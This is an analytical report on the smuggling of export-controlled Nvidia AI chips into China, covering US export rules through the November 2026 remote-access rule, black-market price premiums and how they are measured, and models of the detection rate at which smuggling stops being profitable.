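# Smuggling of controlled AI chips: black-market prices, diversion routes and methods of detection

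## Which AI chips are controlled, how they are sold and who enforces the rules

Smuggling AI chips means sending advanced processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, to buyers who may not receive them without a licence under United States export law. Most of the known trade goes to China. The United States has required a licence to export its most capable AI chips there since October 2022, and a black market supplies Chinese buyers at a markup. The broader term *diversion* covers any movement of a controlled chip to a place or user for which the US government has not authorised its export. For example, a company in Malaysia might buy servers openly and send them on to China a month later.

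### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. It does a very large number of simple calculations at once, so it handles the arithmetic in these models far better than an ordinary computer processor does. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to a later, more powerful generation called Blackwell.

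Data centres usually buy these chips in servers that hold eight each. Fast links connect the eight chips so they can work together on one model, and the server also contains ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. One server fits on a pallet, but a few hundred need a building with a large power supply.

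Governments treat the chips as strategic goods because computing power limits what an AI developer can build and few firms can supply it. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes chips with billions of transistors that only a few companies can manufacture and that need scarce, specialised memory. A government with power over those companies can hope to slow a rival's AI development. The United States says its concern is military. The rule now in force, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists dangers including more effective weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation.

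### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main control threshold of 4,800.

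BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). These covered chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and needed no licence for China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary could no longer order H100s without a licence. This gave Chinese customers who wanted the chips abroad a reason to use front buyers, companies that order in their own name for a hidden customer.

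Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence as well. In July the government changed its position and promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the resulting revenue.

US controls loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, as ABC News reports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. This replaced a presumption of denial, under which an applicant should expect refusal. Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register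 (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the country, and the final recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. The new policy does not cover Blackwell chips.

Even when the US allowed chips to be exported, China could keep them out. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and afterwards pressed large technology companies to buy domestic chips. In January 2026 Chinese customs authorities reportedly told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country, before Beijing approved a first batch for a few large firms. Lawful supply has therefore depended on both governments, and the black-market price moves with their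 decisions.

### The rule of November 2026

The present rules date from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access took effect. It is an interim final rule, which is already binding even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The rule also formally rescinds Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced.

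Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Previously, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy H100s without US approval. Now, before the chips move, BIS receives an application that names the buyer and that investigators can check.

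Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the supplier has to file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centres in Malaysia with chips, and BIS has to read the reports to learn about the deliveries.

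A separate control deals with who uses the chips. Suppliers need a licence for chips going to a data centre, "wherever located", if they have "knowledge" that it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. D:5 is the list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026). The control depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly places the affected data centres inside the embargoed countries.

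"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of TPP added together. At about 15,800 per chip, that comes to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. With B200s, which rate at about 36,000 each, some 330 chips are enough. Developers train leading models on clusters of ten thousand chips and more, so the threshold catches any serious training run in one place while it leaves small rentals alone. The law firm Morrison Foerster goes through the details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

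- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites networked to share resources and balance their workloads as a whole.
- A later change of use counts too. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and then starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.
- Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

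BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a user, because it reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption makes compliance harder to check, since the same accelerators can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies, because countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. The first responses were cooperative in tone. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the details with US authorities, and that Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres because her country did not want to be a transshipment hub. Malaysia's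 trade ministry had announced three days before the rule that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again.

### From designer to data centre

A chip may change hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it and a contract manufacturer, usually in Taiwan, makes it. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE puts eight into a server. The server may then go to a distributor, which buys in bulk, and then to a reseller, which finds the customer. The last buyer is typically a data-centre operator, which may use the servers or rent them out.

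*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from a server builder. A few large firms, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, dominate distribution, and they usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. The resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. Records for tracing a chip are good at the top of this chain and get progressively worse further down.

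Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which a court or agency may infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Under BIS's guidance to exporters, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, a warning sign in a transaction, or "red flag", obliges the seller to inquire, and a seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

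A server builder takes a legal risk if it ships to a buyer who refuses to say where the machines will run. But if the builder sells to an established distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to that buyer, the builder may never learn of the refusal. The government would then have to show what the builder's staff knew, or deliberately avoided learning, about a sale two steps away. Intermediaries thus protect the first seller even when nobody intends it. The new control on data centres also depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction.

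Resellers remain liable, including foreign ones that have never done business in the United States. US agencies say that "the law follows the goods", meaning that American rules apply to every later shipment of a US-controlled item, including *re-export* from one foreign country to another. The rules also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan even if it never enters the United States.

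Applying US export rules to chips abroad is easier than enforcing them against the people who trade them. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company without another agency, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and usually another country's help. US investigators have no automatic right to enter a warehouse in Jakarta or read a Singapore company's books. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing chips through foreign owners may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, and that document checks work best for finding direct sales by American companies to prohibited customers.

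### Smuggling, re-export and remote access

Press reports often use "smuggling" for every way Chinese companies obtain American computing power. The law has treated these methods differently, and anyone judging an old case needs to know which rule applied at the time.

| Conduct | What happens | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Someone sends controlled chips to China without the required licence and conceals it, for instance with false papers | Unlawful for the H100 since October 2022, for the H800 since late 2023 and for the H20 since April 2025 |
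| Unlicensed re-export | A buyer in a third country receives chips lawfully, then ships them to China | The onward shipment needs a licence just as a direct one does. The first sale, to Malaysia for example, mostly needed none until 19 November 2026 |
| Remote access | The chips stay in a data centre abroad and a Chinese company uses them over a network | Generally lawful before 19 November 2026. Supplying the data centre now needs a licence if such use exceeds 12,000,000 TPP |

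Smuggling and unlicensed re-export overlap, since a company that re-exports without a licence usually hides it. Remote access is different because no chip moves. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not lawfully import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in another country. The November rule restricts such rentals but does not ban them entirely.

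The new rule includes statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Until a court rules on these statements, evidence that a Chinese company used chips in Malaysia in 2025 does not by itself show a violation, unlike evidence that the chips left Malaysia for China without a licence.

Reselling controlled chips inside China has not been illegal under Chinese law, even if they arrived in breach of American rules, although an importer who evades Chinese customs duties does commit an offence. Dealers in Shenzhen can therefore advertise H100 servers fairly openly, so outsiders can observe the market and collect prices. Chinese police have also had no reason of their own to trace a server back to whoever brought it in, which leaves that work to the United States and the countries the chips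 pass through.

### The enforcing agency

BIS is small and has many goods to watch besides AI chips. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Much of the new money in 2022 and 2023 went to controls on Russia and a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

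Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The money would support 1,077 positions. Most of the growth is in enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 additional enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to assess licence applications and testify in criminal trials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The Senate committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, three quarters more than the 2026 budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science,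 and Related Agencies, 2027*.

Hiring and training new agents takes time, and in the meantime the November rule adds licence applications from five countries and monthly reports to BIS's work. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the full $450 million would not enable BIS to check everything it has to. They put more hope in checks by exporters or independent auditors under BIS supervision.

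## How to measure the black-market premium

Because Shenzhen dealers trade so openly, outsiders can follow black-market prices from month to month, which they cannot do with volumes. The *premium* is the black-market price in China minus the lawful price of the same product elsewhere, as a percentage of the lawful price. If P is the Chinese price in yuan, L the lawful price in dollars and E the number of yuan to the dollar, then:

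Premium = (P / (E × L) − 1) × 100%

The black-market premium is the percentage by which the black-market price exceeds the lawful price, so a server sold at twice the lawful price carries a premium of 100%. Two estimates of the premium for the B300 server, made within two months of each other in 2026, were 82% and 175%. Most of the gap came from using different lawful prices for comparison.

### Reported prices since 2023

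Most published figures come from a few newsrooms, and other outlets repeat them. T0@st, a news editor at TechPowerUp, recounts that in 2023 two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market offered Reuters reporters A100s, the generation before the H100. Their quotes were close to the HK$150,000 ($19,150) a card that a Hong Kong startup got from vendors who told it to expect no warranty or support.

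The Financial Times had better evidence in July 2025. Its reporters drew on sales contracts and company documents as well as insiders, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* gives the prices they found. The January 2026 price of an H200 server comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

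*Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report, relied on four anonymous industry sources, two of whom also supplied the US price. The Financial Times then interviewed several Chinese chip traders. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* summarises what the Financial Times found, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* also covers older chips. The Chinese technology site 快科技 published the same B300 figures in *对华禁售有钱也能买到* on 26 June 2026, which gives an approximate date for them.

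Prices then rose much faster. *倒卖B300*, an October investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), collected price quotes from brokers in Shenzhen. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cover November. The most recent figure, from 3 December, again comes from the South China Morning Post, and 方 (2026) relayed it in Taiwan in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

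| Date | Product | Price in China | Lawful price | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 100% | T0@st |
| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5 million yuan | About $280,000–330,000 (implied) | 50% | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 17% | Pan and colleagues |
| January 2026 | H200 server | $330,000 | $220,000 (implied) | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
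| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 86% | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000 | 175% | OODA Loop |
| Mid-2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan, from 200,000 in late 2025 | No current price | Not known | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | B300 server | Over 15 million yuan | $550,000 | Over 300% | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | Over 17 million yuan | $550,000 | Over 360% | 财经杂志 |
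| 9 November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 410% | Downing |
| 25 November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | $550,000 | Up to 520% | Stan |
| 3 December 2026 | B300 server | $3 million | $550,000 | 445% | 方 |

The late 2025 and April 2026 premiums use Reuters' exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar, and the September and October ones use about 6.7. The autumn rows keep $550,000 as the lawful price because Caijing still gave that figure in October, but it may now be too low. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, puts $3.4 million at five to six times the US price, which implies roughly $570,000 to $680,000. At $680,000, the premium would be 400%.

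At the end of 2025, the B300's premium in China was 17%, well below the 50% on B200 servers that summer. By April the B300 premium had risen about fivefold, although the Chinese price had gone up only 75%. When the Chinese price is close to the price it is compared with, a modest change or error in either one changes the premium by a large proportion.

### Asking prices and contract prices

The autumn figures are the highest in the series but the weakest evidence. They are asking prices, and dealers who tell reporters that prices are soaring are also promoting their own stock. One broker in the investigation by 财经杂志 flew to Shenzhen in August and waited outside a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying. The 40 or 50 other people there were all middlemen, and he closed no deals in two months. A seller who apparently did have a machine would sell it only if the buyer also ordered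 eight more for later delivery. By December, Shenzhen resellers were telling the South China Morning Post that B300s had sold out, so the server quoted at $3 million may not have been available at all.

The magazine also saw a written purchase contract, which is better evidence. In it, a seller agreed on 8 September to supply B300 servers in Shenzhen within four to eight weeks at 10.3 million yuan each, including tax. That is almost a third less than the 15 million yuan dealers were asking that month for immediate delivery.

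Default risk explains some of the difference. The contract sets a penalty of 30% of the price if the seller diverts the goods to someone else. Suppose a seller has promised a server at 7 million yuan, and the price for immediate delivery reaches 13 million before it arrives. He can break the contract, pay the 2.1 million penalty and still make 3.9 million more than he would by delivering as promised. Buyers know this, so they pay extra for a machine that is already in the country. That part of the price has little to do with the difficulty of getting chips past US controls.

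Comparing a quote that excludes tax with one that includes it can show a price rise that didn't happen. The same dealer had quoted $1.35 million, about 9.06 million yuan, in early August, and the magazine describes the later quote of 10.3 million as an increase of a million yuan in a month. Chinese value-added tax on such imports is 13%, and adding it to the August quote gives 10.24 million. If only the later quote included tax, the price barely changed.

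Large buyers may pay different prices, so a quote for one server on the Shenzhen spot market is a poor guide to what a technology company pays for hundreds. A marketing executive at a chip-service company told the magazine that the more organised import channels take only orders of 128 servers or more.

### One server, several premiums

In April, Pan and colleagues estimated that a B300 server cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, a premium of 82%. In June, the Financial Times gave figures of $1.1 million and $400,000, a premium of 175%. The lower figure for the lawful US price accounts for about three quarters of the difference between these premiums, since combining it with the April price in China would give a premium of 150%.

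The two US prices may describe different machines. The Financial Times gave a typical retail price for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand server, while the Reuters price is for B300 servers in general, which other builders also sell with varying amounts of memory, storage and networking. Lawful prices were also rising. The Reuters sources had put the same server at around $500,000 a few months earlier. The higher baseline looks safer because the Chinese magazine's October investigation also used it, though the magazine may have taken the figure from Reuters.

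Other assumptions also affect the April result. Each row below changes one of them, starting from the exact exchange rate. The values for extra parts and the warranty are invented because no report gives their prices.

| Assumption | April 2026 premium |
|---|---|
| Chinese price rounded to $1 million | 82% |
| 7 million yuan at Reuters' rate of 6.83 | 86% |
| Chinese price includes 13% value-added tax, which the US price does not | 65% |
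| Chinese server contains $50,000 of extra memory and networking | 71% |
| Warranty and support make up 10% of the US price | 107% |
| US price is $400,000 | 156% |

A wrong exchange rate matters less than a wrong baseline, but it can make secondhand figures useless. Tom's Hardware converts the same 600,000 yuan for an A100 server to $82,000 in one sentence and $67,000 in another. At Reuters' April rate, it is about $88,000. A price series should record prices in yuan and convert them once, at the rate of the day.

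Black-market prices can cover more than the chips. According to DIGITIMES, the B200 racks of July 2025 came with software installed, and vendors promised testing and after-sales support. For the H200, the South China Morning Post's 50% premium implies an official price of $220,000. Nvidia charged Chinese customers around $27,000 a chip, according to Reuters reporting repeated in The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. Eight chips at that price cost $216,000, which is close to the implied official price. It seems the newspaper, or its sources, compared the black-market price of a complete server with the official price of the eight chips alone. If so, the like-for-like premium was below 50%.

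Nvidia refuses service and support for diverted machines, so a smuggled server is worth less to its owner than the same server bought lawfully. A price comparison should therefore subtract the value of the warranty from the lawful price, which raises the premium. Local repair shops and sellers' guarantees replace some of the missing support.

A fair comparison also accounts for delivery time. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report that Stan cites, so even a buyer in Texas would have to pay more than the list price to get a server the next day. Analysts who compare a Shenzhen spot quote with an American list price wrongly attribute the extra price of fast delivery to export controls.

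### What can move the premium

Traders most often cite stricter enforcement as the explanation. The Reuters sources tied the spring shortage to charges that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 against a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. The timing fits, because prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply after the charges. But this explanation rests on what traders believe, and several other things changed in the same months.

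Demand in China was growing very quickly. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note in which token usage for the developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and for Alibaba's Qwen models, rose as much as six- or sevenfold in February and March compared with December. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so usage is a rough measure of how much computing the model needs. Older and smaller hardware also became more expensive. The A100 server tripled in price, and the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with startups, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Both prices rose by more than the B300's. That could mean that computing power was scarce in general, or that buyers who could no longer afford a B300 were bidding for older and smaller hardware instead.

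Beijing also restricted supply. When Chinese customs held up H200s in January, companies with urgent needs began asking black-market resellers for them. Chinese customers had ordered more than two million H200s, so even a small fraction of these buyers could demand more chips than the black market can supply. Customs barriers increase demand for smuggled chips, and they also make smuggling harder if officers inspect all incoming servers more closely. Both effects raise the premium without any action by the United States.

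World prices also affect black-market prices. A shortage of memory chips has made servers more expensive everywhere, and the US price of a B300 server rose by about 10% between late 2025 and April 2026. Smugglers pay this increase too when they buy the servers.

### Why a higher premium does not prove that enforcement works

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Let Q be the number of servers smuggled into China each month, in thousands, and P the price per server, in millions of dollars. Buyers take more servers when the price is lower, so demand is P = 1.5 − 0.5Q. Smugglers pay the lawful price of $0.5 million per server, plus smuggling costs that rise with volume because they use the easiest routes first, so supply is P = 0.5 + 0.5Q. Supply and demand meet at 1,000 servers a month and $1 million each, a premium of 100% over the lawful price.

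| What changes | Servers a month | Price in China | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | $1 million | 100% |
| Enforcement adds $400,000 to the cost of smuggling each server | 600 | $1.2 million | 140% |
| Buyers are willing to pay $400,000 more for each server | 1,400 | $1.2 million | 140% |
| Both of these happen | 1,000 | $1.4 million | 180% |
| The lawful price rises by $100,000 | 900 | $1.05 million | 75% |

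The price is exactly the same whether enforcement tightens or demand grows, but smuggling falls by 40% in the first case and grows by 40% in the second. An official who sees only the premium cannot tell which has happened.

The case with both changes is probably closest to 2026. The premium jumps to 180%, but as many servers arrive as in the previous year, so China's stock of chips grows just as fast. Enforcement still keeps some servers out, since 1,400 would have arrived without it.

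When the lawful price rises, the Chinese price also rises but the premium falls, because smugglers absorb part of the increase and the premium is now a percentage of a higher lawful price. So the premium can fall even if enforcement has not weakened.

How much the premium rises when supply falls depends on how sensitive buyers and smugglers are to price. If a few rich companies will pay almost anything, a small loss of supply produces a very large premium. The quotes above $2.5 million this autumn could reflect a large drop in smuggling, or a small drop in a market where the remaining buyers were desperate. Speculation can also raise the premium, because a trader who expects a higher price next month has a reason to hold back stock. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had joined the B300 trade by the autumn.

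### Rents, volumes and substitutes

Rents help because they reflect the current value of a machine's computing power, not its expected resale value. In April 2026 a B300 server in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.76 per chip-hour (for eight chips and 730 hours a month). Outside China, the index of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity, rose steadily from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 by the end of October 2026. Chinese rents in April were therefore close to the world level or below it, while the server cost 86% more in China. The comparison is rough because long contracts usually have lower hourly rates.

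One likely reason is that Chinese companies could still lawfully rent chips abroad, so few of them had to pay much more at home. But the gap was already closing. According to Tom's Hardware, a Financial Times survey around June found that rents inside China matched or exceeded American ones, after abundant smuggled chips had earlier kept them lower. This is good evidence that computing power had become scarcer in China relative to the rest of the world, though either fewer chips arriving or more demand for them could explain it.

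The remote-access rule of November 2026 was close to a natural experiment. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, according to 方. Outside China, Liquid Compute's index fell by 7% to $7.19 between the end of October and 24 November. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s, some of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers. World demand cannot explain why prices rose in China while falling elsewhere. The rule is the obvious cause, because it cut Chinese customers off from much of the foreign supply.

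However, the rule mainly targets rentals. A company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia may now look for a smuggled server in Shenzhen, which raises the premium and encourages more smuggling. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. That would push up the Chinese price too, but it would reduce smuggling by making servers harder to obtain for diversion.

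The number of smuggled chips arriving, if it could be measured well, would show why the premium rose. A higher premium points to enforcement or some other barrier if fewer chips are arriving, and to demand if more are. Even a rough count would be enough, provided investigators used the same method before and after a crackdown.

A rise in the price of lawful substitutes, such as Huawei's AI chips, is weak evidence of higher demand, because buyers also turn to Huawei when enforcement makes smuggled Nvidia chips scarce. Flat prices are more informative. If the B300 doubles in price while Huawei's prices stay the same, general demand for computing power is an unlikely cause, and a blocked smuggling route or a burst of speculation in that one server is more plausible. A policy change could provide another test. If Beijing lets H200s in freely and the B300 premium drops within weeks, with no change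 in American enforcement, then the shortage of H200s had been keeping the premium high.

Completed purchases would provide better price data. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* used more than 100 tenders and academic papers to show that Chinese buyers were obtaining H200s before any lawful sale. Tenders often name the buyer, the configuration and a budget or winning bid. A monthly series of winning bids for one fixed configuration, before tax and with the delivery date noted, would remove most of the errors that the table above corrects.

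## What the markup pays for, and how much detection would remove the profit

At the prices Reuters reported in April 2026, a smuggler could buy a B300 server in the United States for $550,000 and sell it in China for about $1 million. The $450,000 difference has to pay everyone who helps move the server and hide its destination, and cover the loss of servers that the authorities seize. The rest is profit. If the authorities seized a large enough share of the servers, no profit would be left.

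### Who gets paid

Margins differ widely between deals. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling volumes by the research group Epoch AI, lists two deals for which journalists found both the purchase and resale prices. In one, 4,800 chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%, or about $83,000 for every eight chips. In the other, roughly 2,000 chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, a gain of about $212,000 for every eight. 3DTested puts the gross gain on a B200 server in July 2025 at more than $100,000.

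Published accounts of the court cases give payments but no commission rates, so nobody can say exactly how smugglers divide this money. The payments do show that carrying the chips costs very little. A Chinese student earned $600 for taking six Nvidia chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, through Singapore customs, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Semafor. A server is too heavy for a suitcase, but sending one by ordinary air freight in a 150-kilogram crate should still cost well under 1% of its value.

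Front buyers often need little money of their own. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling, bought Nvidia chips from Lenovo through his shell company. Court documents examined by The Wire China show that a Hong Kong logistics company wired his firm $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later he paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million that originated in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In a smaller Florida case, the department alleges that $3.89 million from China funded the scheme.

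Whoever advances the money will want a return. At an assumed 20% a year, three months' interest on a $550,000 server is $27,500, probably more than the freight. Owners in China can recover some of their capital by borrowing against the machines. *Firms linked to Alice Huang get exposed* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that a group of companies raised finance against as many as 764 AI servers and modules valued at $270 million. Such borrowing makes a server cheaper to hold, though it isn't evidence that anyone smuggled it.

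Concealment takes more work than transport, though large schemes can spread the cost over more sales. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes an indictment that alleges false leases, a "friendly" auditor and non-working replica servers to show inspectors. Even if these measures had cost $25 million, that would have been 1% of the $2.5 billion in alleged sales.

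A company insider may not need a share of the markup to benefit from smuggling. The US Department of Justice says the Super Micro defendants acted to increase sales and revenue, and The Stack reports that one of them, co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, controlled $464 million of the company's shares. He would have gained from higher sales even if no smuggler had paid him. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

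Most of a large markup therefore probably goes to people who can obtain servers and are willing to take the legal risk. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one alleged smuggler's draft pitch to new partners, quoted in court records, promised millions in profit per order. But the group's $170 million order fell through because of a company's compliance controls, and so did its next one.

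### The break-even detection rate

Suppose a smuggler buys a server at the lawful price C, spends k on everything else the scheme needs, and sells at P. With probability q, the authorities seize the server before he sells it and he also pays a penalty F. If he succeeds, he gains P − C − k. If they catch him, he loses C + k + F. His expected profit is

(1 − q)(P − C − k) − q(C + k + F) = P − C − k − q(P + F)

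and this is zero when

q = (P − C − k) / (P + F)

Smuggling loses money on average when the share of runs seized exceeds the profit on a successful run divided by the smuggler's loss from a seizure. That loss is the revenue he would have received from the sale plus the penalty.

The table uses the B300 prices from Pan and colleagues for late 2025 and April 2026, plus two later prices from the previous section. With k assumed to be $30,000 a server, it compares no penalty with a penalty equal to the Chinese price.

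| Prices used | C | P | Break-even if F = 0 | Break-even if F = P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $585,000 | 9% | 5% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 42% | 21% |
| September 2026, written contract less tax | $550,000 | $1.36 million | 57% | 29% |
| December 2026, asking price | $550,000 | $3 million | 81% | 40% |

When the margin is thin, small errors in the inputs change the break-even rate substantially. Converting the late 2025 price at 7.1 yuan to the dollar instead of 6.83 lowers the break-even rates to 6% and 3%. If k was $100,000, smugglers lost money at late 2025 prices even with no seizures, but at April prices they would still have broken even with 35% of their servers seized. The break-even rate also depends on the lawful price. Without a penalty, it is 61% if the Chinese price is $1.1 million and the lawful price is $400,000, the figure TechSpot's *Nvidia's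 banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives for Nvidia's own-brand B300 server.

Smugglers continued to bring in B300s in late 2025 at a margin of about $85,000, so they presumably expected to lose fewer than one server in ten. But they may have paid less than the usual US price or made most of their money on other models.

A penalty equal to the April price would be in line with a past fine. Gerut reports that BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of goods to China. A fine of twice the lawful value would be $1.1 million for a B300 server. But a fine tied to the lawful value does not rise with the black-market price. At December's price of $3 million, the same fine gives a break-even rate of 59%, compared with 20% in April.

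### Seizure and later detection

Actual detection rates are hard to compare with these break-even rates. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted computing power had been detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 25% figure is well above the late 2025 break-even rates and between the two April ones. But Epoch AI counts a chip as detected even if investigators learn of it long after it reached China, when the smuggler has already been paid.

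In the formula, let s be the share of detected servers that the authorities seize before the sale. The break-even rate becomes

q = (P − C − k) / (sP + F)

If the authorities seize only a quarter of the servers they detect, the break-even detection rate for April rises from 21% to 34% with a penalty equal to P. With no penalty, it rises to 168%, so smuggling would remain profitable even if the authorities detected every server.

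Penalties also come late. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes a September 2026 indictment over sales that allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). A smuggler who discounts money two years away by 30% will treat a $1 million fine due then as $700,000.

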